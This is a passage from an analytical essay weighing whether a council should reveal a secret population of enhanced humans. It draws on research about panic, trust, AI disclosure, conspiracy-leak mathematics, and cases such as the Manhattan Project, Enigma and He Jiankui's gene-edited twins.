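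The audience was also small. Snopes' *War of the Worlds* reports that the ratings company C.E. Hooper found only 2 per cent of the people it questioned were listening to Welles. CBS ordered its own survey the next day, and Poynter's *Threatened by radio, newspapers exaggerated War of the Worlds panic* says the network's executives were relieved at how few people had tuned in. Frank Stanton, one of those executives, later recalled that those who did hear the programme took it as a prank.

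Pooley and Socolow think newspapers exaggerated the story because radio was becoming a dangerous competitor. That is a good reason to distrust the headlines, but CBS had a motive to play the story down, because people would have blamed the network if listeners had hurt themselves fleeing the fictional Martians. Stanton is therefore not a neutral witness either. The Hooper figure is better evidence because it came from outside both industries.

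Some people certainly were frightened, and callers jammed telephone lines in New York and a few other cities. Socolow, in *The Hyped Panic Over 'War of the Worlds'*, thinks the fright was brief and far less widespread than the broadcast. *Life* magazine staged the well-known photograph of an armed farmer waiting for the aliens. A. Brad Schwartz's book about the broadcast opens with a Manhattan couple who spent their last six dollars on train tickets to escape. The Daily Beast's *The 'War of the Worlds' Panic Is a Myth* (2015) retells the story. Even this couple may not have panicked in Clarke's sense. If an army really had been advancing on Manhattan, leaving by train would have been sensible, and so would telephoning somebody to check.

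The reappraisal removes the best-known example of mass panic, but it doesn't show that people would stay calm. Most Americans did not hear the programme, and many who did knew it was a play, so we can learn little from it about how a population behaves when it believes such news. Anyone the programme fooled could also find out that evening that there were no Martians, whereas the council's citizens would still have the enhanced in office the next day.

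### News of alien life

The Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, prepared a report for NASA on how space exploration might affect society, published as Michael (1960), *Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities for Human Affairs*. Part of it dealt with the discovery of life beyond Earth. According to Darling's *NASA-Brookings Study*, Michael and his collaborators expected reactions to depend on people's social, cultural and religious backgrounds and on what was discovered. They thought people might quickly get used to the existence of simple organisms.

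They were less sure about intelligent life. Gizmodo's *The Brookings Institution Gave NASA Advice* quotes a passage in which they called the consequences "presently unpredictable", because little was known about how people behave in such dramatic circumstances. They recommended studying public attitudes and how peoples and their leaders had reacted to unfamiliar events. This research was partly meant to work out how leaders might share the news with the public or withhold it. Gizmodo jokes that this was a gift to conspiracy theorists, but Michael's group was proposing research on the question, and it called the public's reaction unpredictable rather than predicting a panic.

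Astronomers later wrote protocols for announcing a discovery, but there was little experimental work on how the public would react. In *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?* (2018), Kwon, Bercovici and colleagues believed they were the first to test reactions to an actual announcement. They used a program that measures the percentage of words in a text that belong to categories such as positive emotion, negative emotion, reward and risk.

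One study began with fifteen news articles about possible signs of alien life. Seven covered the 1996 announcement that a meteorite from Mars might contain fossilised microbes, and the others covered a strangely dimming star and a group of Earth-like planets. Positive words made up 1.33 per cent of the text and negative words 0.50 per cent.

The researchers then asked about 500 Americans, recruited online, to imagine that scientists had just discovered microbes beyond Earth. When participants described how they would react themselves, 5.14 per cent of their words were positive and 1.32 per cent were negative. The gap was smaller when they described how humanity would react, with 3.81 per cent positive and 2.97 per cent negative.

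On average, participants expected to take the news better than other people would. Kwon and colleagues suggest that this may be a form of illusory superiority, the common tendency to rate oneself above others. If the twelve councillors share this tendency, each could be confident that he would stay calm and still vote for secrecy because he expects others to react worse.

In the last study, 505 other Americans read one of two real *New York Times* articles with the source and date removed. The 256 who read about the Martian microbes used far more positive words than negative ones (4.69 against 0.52 per cent). The other 249, who read about the synthetic cell that Craig Venter's laboratory announced in 2010, also used more positive words than negative ones, but by a smaller margin (5.10 against 2.01 per cent). The difference between the groups was only marginally significant, and the articles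 differed in length.

The synthetic cell is the closer match for an artificial human because people made it. Words about risk were about four times as common in the responses to it, at 1.05 per cent against 0.26 per cent. But words about reward were also more common, and the balance between reward and risk did not differ significantly between the two groups.

In the second study, participants also rated how strongly they agreed that they would be concerned about risks and excited about rewards. The average was 4.00 for risks and 2.52 for rewards. Kwon and colleagues take this to mean that people saw more risk than reward, which contradicts the word counts. But on the scale as they print it, 1 means "strongly agree" and 7 means "strongly disagree", which would mean that people were more excited than worried. Either the description of the scale or the interpretation seems to be wrong, so it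 would be unwise to rely on these ratings.

Even without that problem, the results are weak evidence about reactions to the council's announcement. Unlike enhanced or artificial humans, microbes on Mars could not become judges or outperform people's children in exams. Nobody had hidden the fossils from the participants for years, and the participants could return to their lives after a survey of about ten minutes. Counting words also measures how people write about news, which may differ from what they do about it.

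Kwon and colleagues warn that people might react very differently to intelligent aliens, because such aliens would bring different threats and opportunities. They add that, according to polls, many Americans think intelligent aliens have already visited Earth, and society has not broken down. That is mildly reassuring, but most of these people presumably still think that humans run the government, and the council's news would disturb that belief.

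### Lower trust in what people have learned about

A population can receive such news without panicking and still treat the people or machines involved differently. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each is tempted to let the other cooperate alone. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least fifty rounds each, about half against another person and the rest against a bot that learned as it played.

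The researchers told roughly half the players the truth about their partner and lied to the others, so some played a human they believed to be a bot, or a bot they believed to be human. This let the researchers separate the effect of the label from the effect of how the partner played.

People cooperated in 46 per cent of their decisions with bots and 41 per cent with humans, regardless of what they were told about their partner. But people who thought they were playing a bot cooperated less, whether or not it was one. Bots that passed as human got more cooperation than real humans did. Telling people that their partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, which removed all of this advantage.

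The timing of this effect also suggests that it was not panic. The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it mattered from the second round through the fiftieth, even with a cooperative bot, so this was a steady reluctance rather than a shock that wore off. Another 190 people knew that they were playing a bot and also read that players do better if they treat it like a human, but this advice made little difference to how they behaved.

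The bots adapted as well. Each began by expecting the payoff that both players get from cooperating, and lowered this expectation when its partner's choices earned it less. Bots whose partners knew they were bots ended up expecting less, which made them less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Something similar could happen to enhanced people. If an enhanced minister's colleagues stop sharing information with her after the announcement, she may stop sharing it with them, and each side will then have evidence that the other is unreliable.

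Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues think people might agree to let machines hide that they are machines in some settings. They compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen so the jury won't know a player's sex. A bot can't ask each person for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a bot, so people would have to agree on a general policy beforehand. That agreement would give the policy second-order publicity, which the council's secret lacks.

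Trust can also fall when the news is about someone's methods. In a 2025 study, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran thirteen experiments with more than 5,000 participants to test how people react when someone admits to using generative AI at work. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that trust fell in every experiment. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less when they learned that he had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less. Trust fell even when the disclosure was worded more softly, for example by adding that a human had checked the result, and even among people who often used AI themselves.

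Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), tried to find out why. They analysed written interviews and then ran an experiment in which people read a description of someone's work. When the person admitted using AI, the work seemed less typical of how people do such a job, and the person seemed less committed to the job and less authentic. Trust fell as a result. An enhanced judge's work might also seem less typical, and she might seem less authentic. She does her own work, but people may feel that her success isn't really hers.

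Disclosing AI use may not always lower trust, and the effect may not last. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles that had no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure, or a detailed one, and found that not every kind of disclosure lowers readers' trust. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the effect will fade as AI becomes more common.

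A fall in trust can also be a reasonable response to the news rather than a policy failure. Students who think a professor should read their essays learn something relevant when they find out that he used a program instead. They trusted him more before only because they didn't know. The same would be true of some voters who trusted an enhanced minister less after the announcement.

Many people already have little trust in AI. The 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey, found that 32 per cent of Americans trust AI, according to UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*. That figure is easy to misuse in an argument about disclosure, because it measures confidence in a technology, not what people want to know about the most advanced systems or whom they would believe. Someone who distrusts AI might want a company to publish everything about its unreleased models, or might not believe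 anything the company published. It would be more useful to ask people whether they want to hear about a dangerous ability before anyone has found a defence against it, and whether they would believe the news from a company, a minister or an independent scientist.

### Anger at having been deceived

Schilke and Reimann's experiments also bear on who should break the news. Schilke told Ober that trust drops further when somebody else exposes a person's use of AI than when the person admits it, and he called such exposure the "worst possible outcome" for trust. People who find out this way seem to hold the concealment against the person as well as the use of AI.

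This doesn't prove that disclosure preserves more trust than silence. If admitting a fact lowered trust by twenty points and exposure lowered it by thirty, someone who cared only about keeping trust would do better to stay silent unless the chance of exposure was above two in three. (The thirty is invented, since Ober gives no figure for exposure.) The finding is a stronger argument for disclosure when a secret is likely to come out, or when the people who keep it will still need the public's trust afterwards.

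The reaction to Google Duplex suggests that people can object to concealment even when they lose nothing by it. Duplex was an automated assistant that phoned restaurants and other businesses to make bookings, using "ums" and "ahs" to sound human. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues report that critics considered this deceitful at the least, and some found it horrifying. The restaurant still got its booking, but the critics wanted the machine to say at the start of the call that it was a machine.

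None of this evidence measures anger directly. The experiments on AI use measured trust, and the critics of Duplex were commentators, not a sample of the people it had called. To tell the reactions apart, a researcher could give everyone the same news about a hidden group but tell only some of them that officials had known about it for eight years. If those who were told this were no more afraid of the hidden people or hostile to them, but much less willing to believe officials, the loss of trust would be anger at the deception, or at least its main political effect.

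Clarke describes what this loss of belief can do. While the American army was destroying its chemical weapons stockpile, it assured people that none of the chemicals could escape. Mustard gas and sarin did escape, and the army then said there had been no danger. Researchers found that many people did not trust the army's promises. Clarke worries that people may not believe its instructions if there is a serious leak.

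When the council tells the public, it may need a frightened crowd to believe that the judge next door is harmless, that she did not choose to be enhanced, and that she may not even have known. If it has spent eight years denying that people like her exist, the crowd will have little reason to trust what it says about her. The council's lie, meant to protect the enhanced, could then leave them without a credible defender.

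## How long can a secret of this size be kept?

The council's case for silence depends on the chance that somebody exposes the secret within eight years, which the council can only guess. In the invented figures used to test Sidgwick's argument, silence saved lives only if that chance was below one in three. The physicist David Robert Grimes has published a formula that appears to give this chance.

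### Grimes's formula

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) wanted to show that some popular conspiracy theories would require too many people to stay quiet for too long. He assumes that each person who knows a secret has a small chance, p, of exposing it in any year, by accident or on purpose. The chance that one person keeps it for the year is therefore 1 − p. If N people know it and act independently, the chance that they all keep it that year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them exposes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

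Grimes treats that last figure as the average number of exposures per year. He also assumes that exposures arrive at random, as cars do at a traffic light. The chance that the secret has failed by year t is then:

L(t) = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Suppose 5,000 people know a secret and each has a 4 in a million chance of exposing it in any given year. The secret then has about a one in fifty chance of being exposed each year, and the chance that it has been exposed reaches one half after about 35 years. With 50 people this takes roughly 3,500 years, and with 130,000 it takes less than two.

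Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out. Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of America's National Security Agency (NSA), in 2013. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis in Alabama and withheld treatment from them. Frederic Whitehurst revealed that the FBI's laboratory was producing unsound forensic evidence. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and worked backwards to p. The result was 4.09 in a million for PRISM, with 30,000 people over six years, and 245 in a million for the FBI case, with 500 people over six years.

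He used the lowest value on purpose. If a faked moon landing would probably come out within four years even when everyone involved is extraordinarily discreet, it would come out sooner with ordinary people. That is a sensible way to argue that large secrets fail. But the council wants to know whether a small secret will last, and for that purpose the same choice is reckless, because it assumes the discretion that the council needs to establish. The higher value gives very different times until the chance of exposure reaches one half:

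| People who know | p = 4 in a million | p = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14,400 years | 236 years |
| 50 | 3,500 years | 57 years |
| 5,000 | 35 years | 1 year |
| 130,000 | 1.7 years | 0.7 years |

### What is wrong with it

Some of the faults are mathematical. For secrets whose keepers gradually die, the original paper's graphs showed the chance that the secret had already been exposed rising for some decades and then falling. Robbins objected in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that an exposed secret cannot become secret again. In March 2016, five weeks after the original paper, Grimes (2016) published *Correction*, which replaced the formula for these cases with one that adds up the risk year by year, so that the chance can only rise. The results for secrets with a constant number of keepers did not change.

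The formula also treats the chance of an exposure in a given year, which can't exceed one, as an average number of exposures, which can. However many people know, it therefore never gives an even chance of exposure in less than about eight months. Grimes (2021) applied the same p week by week in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* and found that a plot involving all 886,640 employees of fourteen drug companies would reach an even chance of exposure in 11 weeks. The yearly formula gives about 37 weeks. An estimate shouldn't depend on whether one counts in weeks or years, though the difference hardly matters when only a few thousand people know.

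The data are a bigger problem. The 30,000 people in the PRISM estimate are the NSA's whole staff, and Robbins thinks the true number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, p would be a hundred times higher. Grimes accepts that he probably overcounted and that this makes p too low, which again suits his argument but not the council's. None of his three examples is a secret shared by ten or twenty people, so the first row of the table is extrapolation.

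Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that the estimate of p may instead be too high, because all three secrets came out and nobody knows how many others never did. Grimes concedes this possibility. Hagen also objects that Grimes dates the Tuskegee deception from 1947, when penicillin was available and the doctors withheld it, although they had been deceiving the men since 1932. Counting all forty years would lower p for that case to about 2.6 in a million. At that rate, a secret kept by 5,000 people would take 53 years to reach an even chance of exposure.

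The doctors running the Tuskegee study published their findings in medical journals throughout its forty years. The deception worked because the men in the study did not read the journals, and most of the 6,700 people Hagen treats as keeping the secret were not keeping one. This weakens Hagen's conclusion that nobody can dismiss a similar conspiracy theory merely because it is forty years old.

The formula also assumes that any leak is enough to expose a secret. Hagen shows that Grimes's own examples contradict this. In 2006 an AT&T technician, Mark Klein, said that the company was giving the NSA access to huge amounts of data. Newspapers reported it and Congress took an interest, but little happened. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also spoke out before Snowden, who succeeded because he brought documents. In the Tuskegee case, a group of Black professionals sent an editorial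 about the study to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and nothing came of it. So p has to cover both the chance that somebody talks and the chance that the public believes them.

Leaks also affect one another. Grimes calls his model "memoryless", meaning that a secret is no more likely to fail this year because somebody nearly exposed it last year. In practice, one councillor who hints at the truth may encourage a second, or may frighten the other eleven into greater care. An official's dismissal, a divorce or a lost election can change several people's motives at once. Grimes also leaves out discovery by outsiders, who may work out the secret from a pattern they notice, without any leak.

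### The Manhattan Project

The American programme to build an atomic bomb employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but most did not know what they were making. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, divided the work so that people learned only what their jobs required. Congress paid for it through vague entries in the military budget, and only a few of its leaders learned the purpose. Harry Truman received a full briefing only after he became president.

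Information about the Manhattan Project leaked before Hiroshima, although the project is usually called the best-kept secret of the war. Captured German physicists were astonished by the news of the bombing and at first suspected propaganda. But American newspapers had printed hints about atomic weapons, and in the last months before the bombing many politicians and journalists in Washington knew that the army was working on something of the kind. In the Soviet Union, the physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and worked out why. Spies, including Klaus Fuchs at the Los Alamos laboratory, supplied the details. When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, Stalin already knew about the project.

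Groves wanted to keep the bomb secret from the Soviet Union as well as from Germany. The Soviet Union found out about it, while most American voters and most of their elected officials did not. The council therefore needs to know whether its neighbour knows the secret, as well as how many people do.

### The Franck Report

Some Manhattan Project scientists did not think the atomic bomb could stay secret, or that the people keeping the secret should decide alone how to end it. In *The Franck Report* (1945), Franck, Hughes and colleagues wrote to the government from the project's Chicago laboratory on 11 June, about five weeks before the first test. They described themselves as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware".

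The Franck Report of June 1945 argued that secrecy about the atomic bomb would protect the United States for no more than "a few years". According to the report, the basic physics was common knowledge, and British scientists knew most of the rest. Russian scientists had understood the implications by 1940 and could repeat the work. After the war, the project's own staff would scatter to universities and continue related research. The committee expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American lead and eight or ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, though historians still argue about how much time espionage saved it.

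The committee thought the secret would end anyway, and that how it ended might decide whether countries could agree to control the weapon. It argued that if the United States secretly prepared an atomic bomb and suddenly dropped it on Japan, other nations would be unlikely to trust an American offer to renounce the weapon. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations. It said the United States could then use the bomb against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

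The committee favored openness only if a treaty was possible. Otherwise, it wanted the government to delay any demonstration so that other countries would have to guess whether the bomb worked. Its *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* later adds that waiting was also dangerous. Enough might leak to start an arms race, and other nations would be suspicious once they confirmed that America had been developing the bomb in secret. The choice depended on whether the public would keep paying for research without seeing any results.

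Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. According to the Nuclear Museum, one of Stimson's aides lied to Franck, who did not get to see Stimson. Four leading physicists on the government's scientific panel then concluded that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that they thought military use might best serve peace, provided the United States informed its allies first. On 21 June the committee in charge of atomic policy, which Stimson chaired, decided to use the bomb without warning. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) finds that neither the panel nor the committee seriously considered the proposals for international control.

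The panel may have been right about Japan. A demonstration might have failed or impressed nobody, and the war was killing people every day. But the Franck committee also asked what other countries would believe afterwards, and the people who could have answered for those countries did not know there was a decision to make. The committee's report was itself secret. It existed in six copies, and project officials inked out some of its sentences. According to the historian Wellerstein (2012), it argued that secrecy would be futile in peacetime, but the committee could not say so publicly without breaking the law.

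### The Smyth Report

The government chose the day the public learned about the bomb, and it had prepared what to say next. On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, it published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, known as the Smyth Report. Groves had commissioned this history of the project from the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth.

The Smyth Report gave readers a great deal of information, including how the Manhattan Project had grown and the physics on which it relied. In his foreword, Groves wrote that the book contained everything he could release without harming security, and warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission faced severe penalties. A project scientist preparing a lecture could therefore check the book to see whether a fact was safe to mention. The book left out the method of crushing a plutonium core with explosives, which had made the Nagasaki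 bomb possible.

This turned a deep secret into a shallow one within a week. Americans now knew that the bomb existed, roughly how it worked, and that officials were withholding the rest. They could now argue about atomic policy, and they did, but the book came too late for them to debate whether to bomb Hiroshima. It also put the government's version before the public long before any other. Because physics was easier to declassify than chemistry or engineering, readers got the impression that physicists had built the bomb almost by themselves.

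### Dolly the sheep

A much smaller group kept the secret of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. She was born at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh on 5 July 1996, and the public heard about her in late February 1997. Her makers at Roslin and its commercial partner, PPL Therapeutics, knew about her, as did the editors and referees of *Nature*, which was to publish the result.

The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep delayed announcing her birth because they needed to confirm that she was a clone and protect a possible patent, and because journals dislike publishing results that newspapers have already reported. They chose a date for the announcement, but the *Observer* printed the story a few days before their paper came out. Much the same happened in 2018 to He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who edited the genes of human embryos, and in 2026 to Anthropic, whose model Claude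 Mythos became known through a leak.

The early story gave Roslin an awkward weekend, but the scientists had a finished paper and a live sheep to show reporters, so nobody had to take their word for it. Specialists also had some notice, because the institute had announced in 1996 that it had cloned two lambs from embryo cells. By Pozen's test, that notice made Dolly a shallower secret than she seemed to the newspapers.

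The seven-month delay in announcing Dolly the sheep did the public little harm. Nobody could yet clone a person, and within days of the announcement the American president, Bill Clinton, asked his bioethics commission for advice. Other governments began to discuss bans. If Roslin had been hiding a cloned child, the delay would have been much harder to defend.

### Enigma

The longest-kept of these secrets shows that a large one can last for decades. Polish mathematicians first broke Germany's Enigma cipher machine in the early 1930s, and told the British and French in 1939. By the end of the war, around 10,000 people worked for the British codebreaking organisation at Bletchley Park, though many saw only a small part of the process. Commanders who received the decoded messages also knew about the codebreaking. Most people in Britain learned of it only in 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, who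 had supervised the distribution of this intelligence, published *The Ultra Secret*.

If we ignore deaths and count all 10,000 people, Grimes's formula with the lower p gives the secret about a one in three chance of lasting those 29 years, so its survival was lucky but not astonishing. With the higher p, the chance is practically zero. The FBI laboratory's staff therefore cannot be a good guide to how well everyone keeps secrets, and the people at Bletchley may be no better a guide to how well a council would keep them.

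Bletchley Park's staff had signed the Official Secrets Act, and most believed in what they had done. They also had little reason to talk. The war was over, and a former clerk who told her husband would not have exposed a crime or changed who governed Britain. The government still wanted silence, partly because other countries continued to use machines similar to Enigma.

The secret had leaked before 1974 without becoming widely known. The writer David Irving came across it in the early 1960s while researching a book on German rockets and agreed not to publish it. Accounts appeared in Poland and then in France, where a former intelligence officer described the Polish work in 1973. The British government then let Winterbotham publish, though he had to write from memory. The government chose the timing, but other people's disclosures were reducing its options.

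### The council's chances

If only the twelve councillors know, the chance of exposure over eight years is about one in 2,600 using the lower value of p and about one in forty using the higher. Either would satisfy a utilitarian who needed the chance to be below one in three. But most of the three hundred presumably know what they are, and including them raises the chance to 1 per cent using the lower value and about 45 per cent using the higher. Only the first of these is below one in three, so the council can't use the formula to determine whether silence would save lives. These figures also leave out parents, doctors, and anyone who ran the breeding programme and kept the papers.

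The cases suggest that what a leaker could prove and what outsiders could notice matter more than how many people know. A clerk from Bletchley had only her memory, but somebody who wanted to expose the judge could send a sample of the judge's hair to a laboratory. If the difference is in the judge's genes, her cells would be as useful to a leaker as the documents that Snowden had and Klein lacked. An outsider could also notice a pattern without a leaker's help, as Flerov did. A statistician might wonder why so many of the country's best generals, judges and examination candidates had grandparents in the same few towns, and each promotion would give her another case to study.

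How long a secret lasts also depends on people's motives for revealing it. At Bletchley, those motives mostly faded once the war was won. In the council's country they would grow as the election approached, because a losing candidate who learned that his opponent was enhanced would have much to gain by saying so.

Hagen also argues, following the philosopher David Coady, that a plot can succeed even if it is later exposed, because many plots need secrecy only until they have achieved their purpose. The council needs only eight years of secrecy, compared with the 29 that Enigma had and the forty of Tuskegee. PRISM stayed secret for six years with 30,000 people in the know, by Grimes's worst-case figure.

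## Does the public have a right to know who is enhanced or artificial?

A council that has decided to tell the public must also decide whether to publish the three hundred names. People could claim two rights against it. The first is a right to know that somebody has bred, edited or built people, roughly how many there are, and what the process does to them. The second is a right to know who those people are.

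The public's right to know about the practice is easier to defend than a right to know who is enhanced. Somebody chose to run the breeding programme, and its results affect nine million people who had no say in it. The enhanced judge did not choose her origin, which is a private fact in Dentith's sense. A government could tell people everything about a practice and still refuse to identify anyone, and something close to this has happened with the world's first gene-edited children.

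### The first gene-edited children

In June 2017 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, met two couples who were having trouble conceiving. Both husbands had HIV. He offered to edit their embryos with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells. Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019) explains that the babies did not need the edit to avoid catching HIV from their fathers, because washing the sperm prevents that. The edit was supposed to protect them from infection later in life, and they could pass it on to their own children.

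Eight couples eventually enrolled. One woman gave birth to twin girls, apparently in October 2018, though the first news reports gave November. One twin had the edit in only one of her two copies of the gene, so it would not protect her. A second woman was already pregnant, and her baby became the third edited child.

Ryan Ferrell, whom He Jiankui had hired to handle public relations, later listed about sixty people outside the research team who had known or suspected what was happening. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor who had helped write an American report on gene editing, heard about the plan in January 2018. Porteus spent at least half an hour angrily explaining why it was wrong and assumed he had stopped it, but the trial was already under way. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He Jiankui's sequencing company, learned of the first pregnancy by email that April. Mello replied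 that the experiment put the child's health at risk and that he would rather not hear any more. The Associated Press article *US Nobelist stayed on as adviser to Chinese scientist He Jiankui’s firm* reports that he remained an adviser until the news became public.

Two outsiders, the geneticist Yu Jun and He Jiankui's former doctoral adviser Michael Deem, watched the first meeting with the couples. Yu told *Science* that he had been chatting about something else and that what happened in the room was not his business. In *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, Williams cites a later report that Deem regularly received data about the research subjects. Deem denies this through his lawyers.

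Someone who picks his own confidants can also drop the critical ones. Rudolf Jaenisch, a biologist at MIT, said early on that He Jiankui's idea of creating CRISPR babies was nuts. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019), He Jiankui never told Jaenisch anything more.

*Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (Kofler, 2019) reports that scientists who knew defended their silence partly by saying they were unsure what He Jiankui intended. That excuse is reasonable for Porteus but poor for anyone who had received an email about a pregnancy. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment* (2018) quotes a scientist who thought those who knew had an ethical duty, but not a legal one, to speak up. It was also unclear whom they should have told. A warning in April would have come too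 late for the twins but might have prevented the second pregnancy.

He Jiankui planned to announce the births a month or two after a summit on genome editing in Hong Kong, together with a journal article and an exclusive story for the Associated Press. But *Nature* requires authors to register clinical trials, so on 8 November he posted a description of his trial in a public Chinese registry. About sixty outsiders had known or suspected the secret, but it became public because the reporter Antonio Regalado found the registry entry. MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018) came out two days before the summit opened. The Associated Press then published its own account, and He Jiankui presented his data in Hong Kong while more than a million people watched online.

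Publicity was immediately useful because it let outsiders look for mistakes. The Associated Press had shown the draft article in confidence to Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing specialist, who saw signs that the editing had gone wrong in ways the draft did not acknowledge. Musunuru later argued that scientists everywhere needed to see the paper for that reason.

### What the companies disclose

A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019, and he was released in 2022. *Китайский «доктор Франкенштейн»* (2026), from the Russian news site Holod, relays an interview he gave to the *New York Times*. He lives in Beijing, where a sponsor he would not name pays for his flat and bodyguard. He said that public attitudes had changed and cited a poll by Sun Yat-sen University. If he meant the university's 2018 poll, he had commissioned it himself. New Chinese rules ban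 altering the DNA of human reproductive cells but leave some room for research, and do not make clear whether anyone may ever use edited embryos to produce children.

American law forbids starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but several start-ups have been working towards doing so. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three that reporters identified in 2025: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. It also describes a meeting in Berkeley that June, where about a hundred scientists, investors and would-be parents discussed editing embryos to prevent disease and to make people smarter and stronger. The organisers let attendees use what they heard but not reveal who was there, though they later posted some talks online.

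Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian article, summarises press reports that Preventive, based in San Francisco, has raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The reports also say it has considered doing early research in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules may be looser. Its founder says it is not planning to implant embryos and will publish its results, good or bad, before considering any trial in people.

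Manhattan Genomics closed after its founders fell out. Undark dates the closure to March 2026, while the Bulgarian site Dir.bg says the company lasted four months from its founding in August 2025. One founder, Cathy Tie, has since started Origin Genomics and promises to work transparently. In September 2026 she showed reporters around its New York laboratory, including the tank that holds its donated embryos, for NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), but asked them not to give the address, for security reasons. Her scientists are testing gene editors on cells and have not started a pregnancy.

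This is far more than He Jiankui told the public before his trial, but the companies are choosing what to show. Preventive's promise to publish first is more useful than a laboratory tour because outsiders can see whether the company keeps it. In 2019 a panel of experts suggested a stronger check, an international registry of all gene-editing experiments, with journals refusing papers from unregistered projects. The registry could list the number of pregnancies and the genes involved without identifying any families. The threat of refusal would work on people like He Jiankui, who badly wanted a paper in *Nature*, but a clinic selling edited embryos to rich parents might not care about journals.

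### Protecting the children

He Jiankui called the twins Lulu and Nana to protect their identities, and the public still does not know their real names or the third child's. People have been able to debate gene editing well without knowing those names.

Some of the secrecy around the case has protected adults instead. In 2019, MIT Technology Review found that Chinese censors were removing news stories in which reporters asked what had happened to the twins, and that American universities had given incomplete accounts of their own researchers' involvement. Neither was necessary to hide a child's name. A council that cites the safety of three hundred enhanced people as its reason for secrecy would also need watching, because it could hide papers that embarrass it in the same confidential file.

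Anonymity makes claims harder to check. Dana Carroll, a gene-editing scientist, complained a year after the births that nobody had tested a drop of the girls' blood to verify the edit, or confirmed that the girls existed. But an independent doctor could test them and publish the result without naming them.

In 2022 two Chinese bioethicists, Qiu Renzong and Lei Ruipeng, asked the government to set up a research centre to look after the three children. They also wanted the children's genomes sequenced regularly for life, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Jailed scientist Dr He Jiankui should be made responsible for children*. *How to protect the first ‘CRISPR babies’ prompts ethical debate* (Mallapaty, 2022) reports that other scientists welcomed the discussion but feared needless surveillance. Doctors have good reason to check for damage from the editing, but a girl who has to visit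 a special institute every year will want to know why, and so will her classmates.

Experts disagree about whether the twins should ever learn that they were part of a notorious experiment. The twins have a stronger claim to the information than any stranger, since they may want to have children and could pass on the edit. Nobody has followed enough edited children to know how they react to the news or when they should hear it.

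### What donor conception suggests about timing

The best available evidence comes from children conceived with donated eggs or sperm, or carried by a surrogate. Like the edited twins, they have an unusual origin that their parents know about and could hide. Susan Golombok and her colleagues at Cambridge have followed a group of these British families since the children were one. At each visit they asked whether the parents had told the child, so the study did not rely on adults remembering when they found out.

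*The role of age of disclosure of biological origins* (Ilioi, Blake and colleagues, 2016) reports on the families when the children were 14. It covers 87 such families and 54 in which the mother had conceived naturally. Parents in 31 of the 87 had not told the child. The rest had told 21 children by age three, 25 between four and six, and 10 at seven or later.

According to their mothers, the children who had not been told were doing as well as those who had, and as well as those in the comparison families. Among the children who knew, the age at which they were told made a difference. One questionnaire measured family problems, with scores of 30 and above suggesting serious trouble. Mothers who had told their children by age three averaged 8, those who had told them between four and six averaged 9, and those who had waited longer averaged 21. The children's own scores averaged 11, 16 and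 22. The children told before age seven also reported greater wellbeing, though not fewer emotional or behavioural problems.

*A longitudinal study of families formed through third-party assisted reproduction* (Golombok, Jones and colleagues, 2023) followed up 65 of the families when the children were 20, along with 52 comparison families. Overall, the two groups were again doing equally well. But half of the young adults who had learned their origins after age seven reported problems in family relationships, compared with 12.5 per cent of those who had learned earlier, according to the University of Cambridge. Among mothers, the figures were 22 and 7 per cent.

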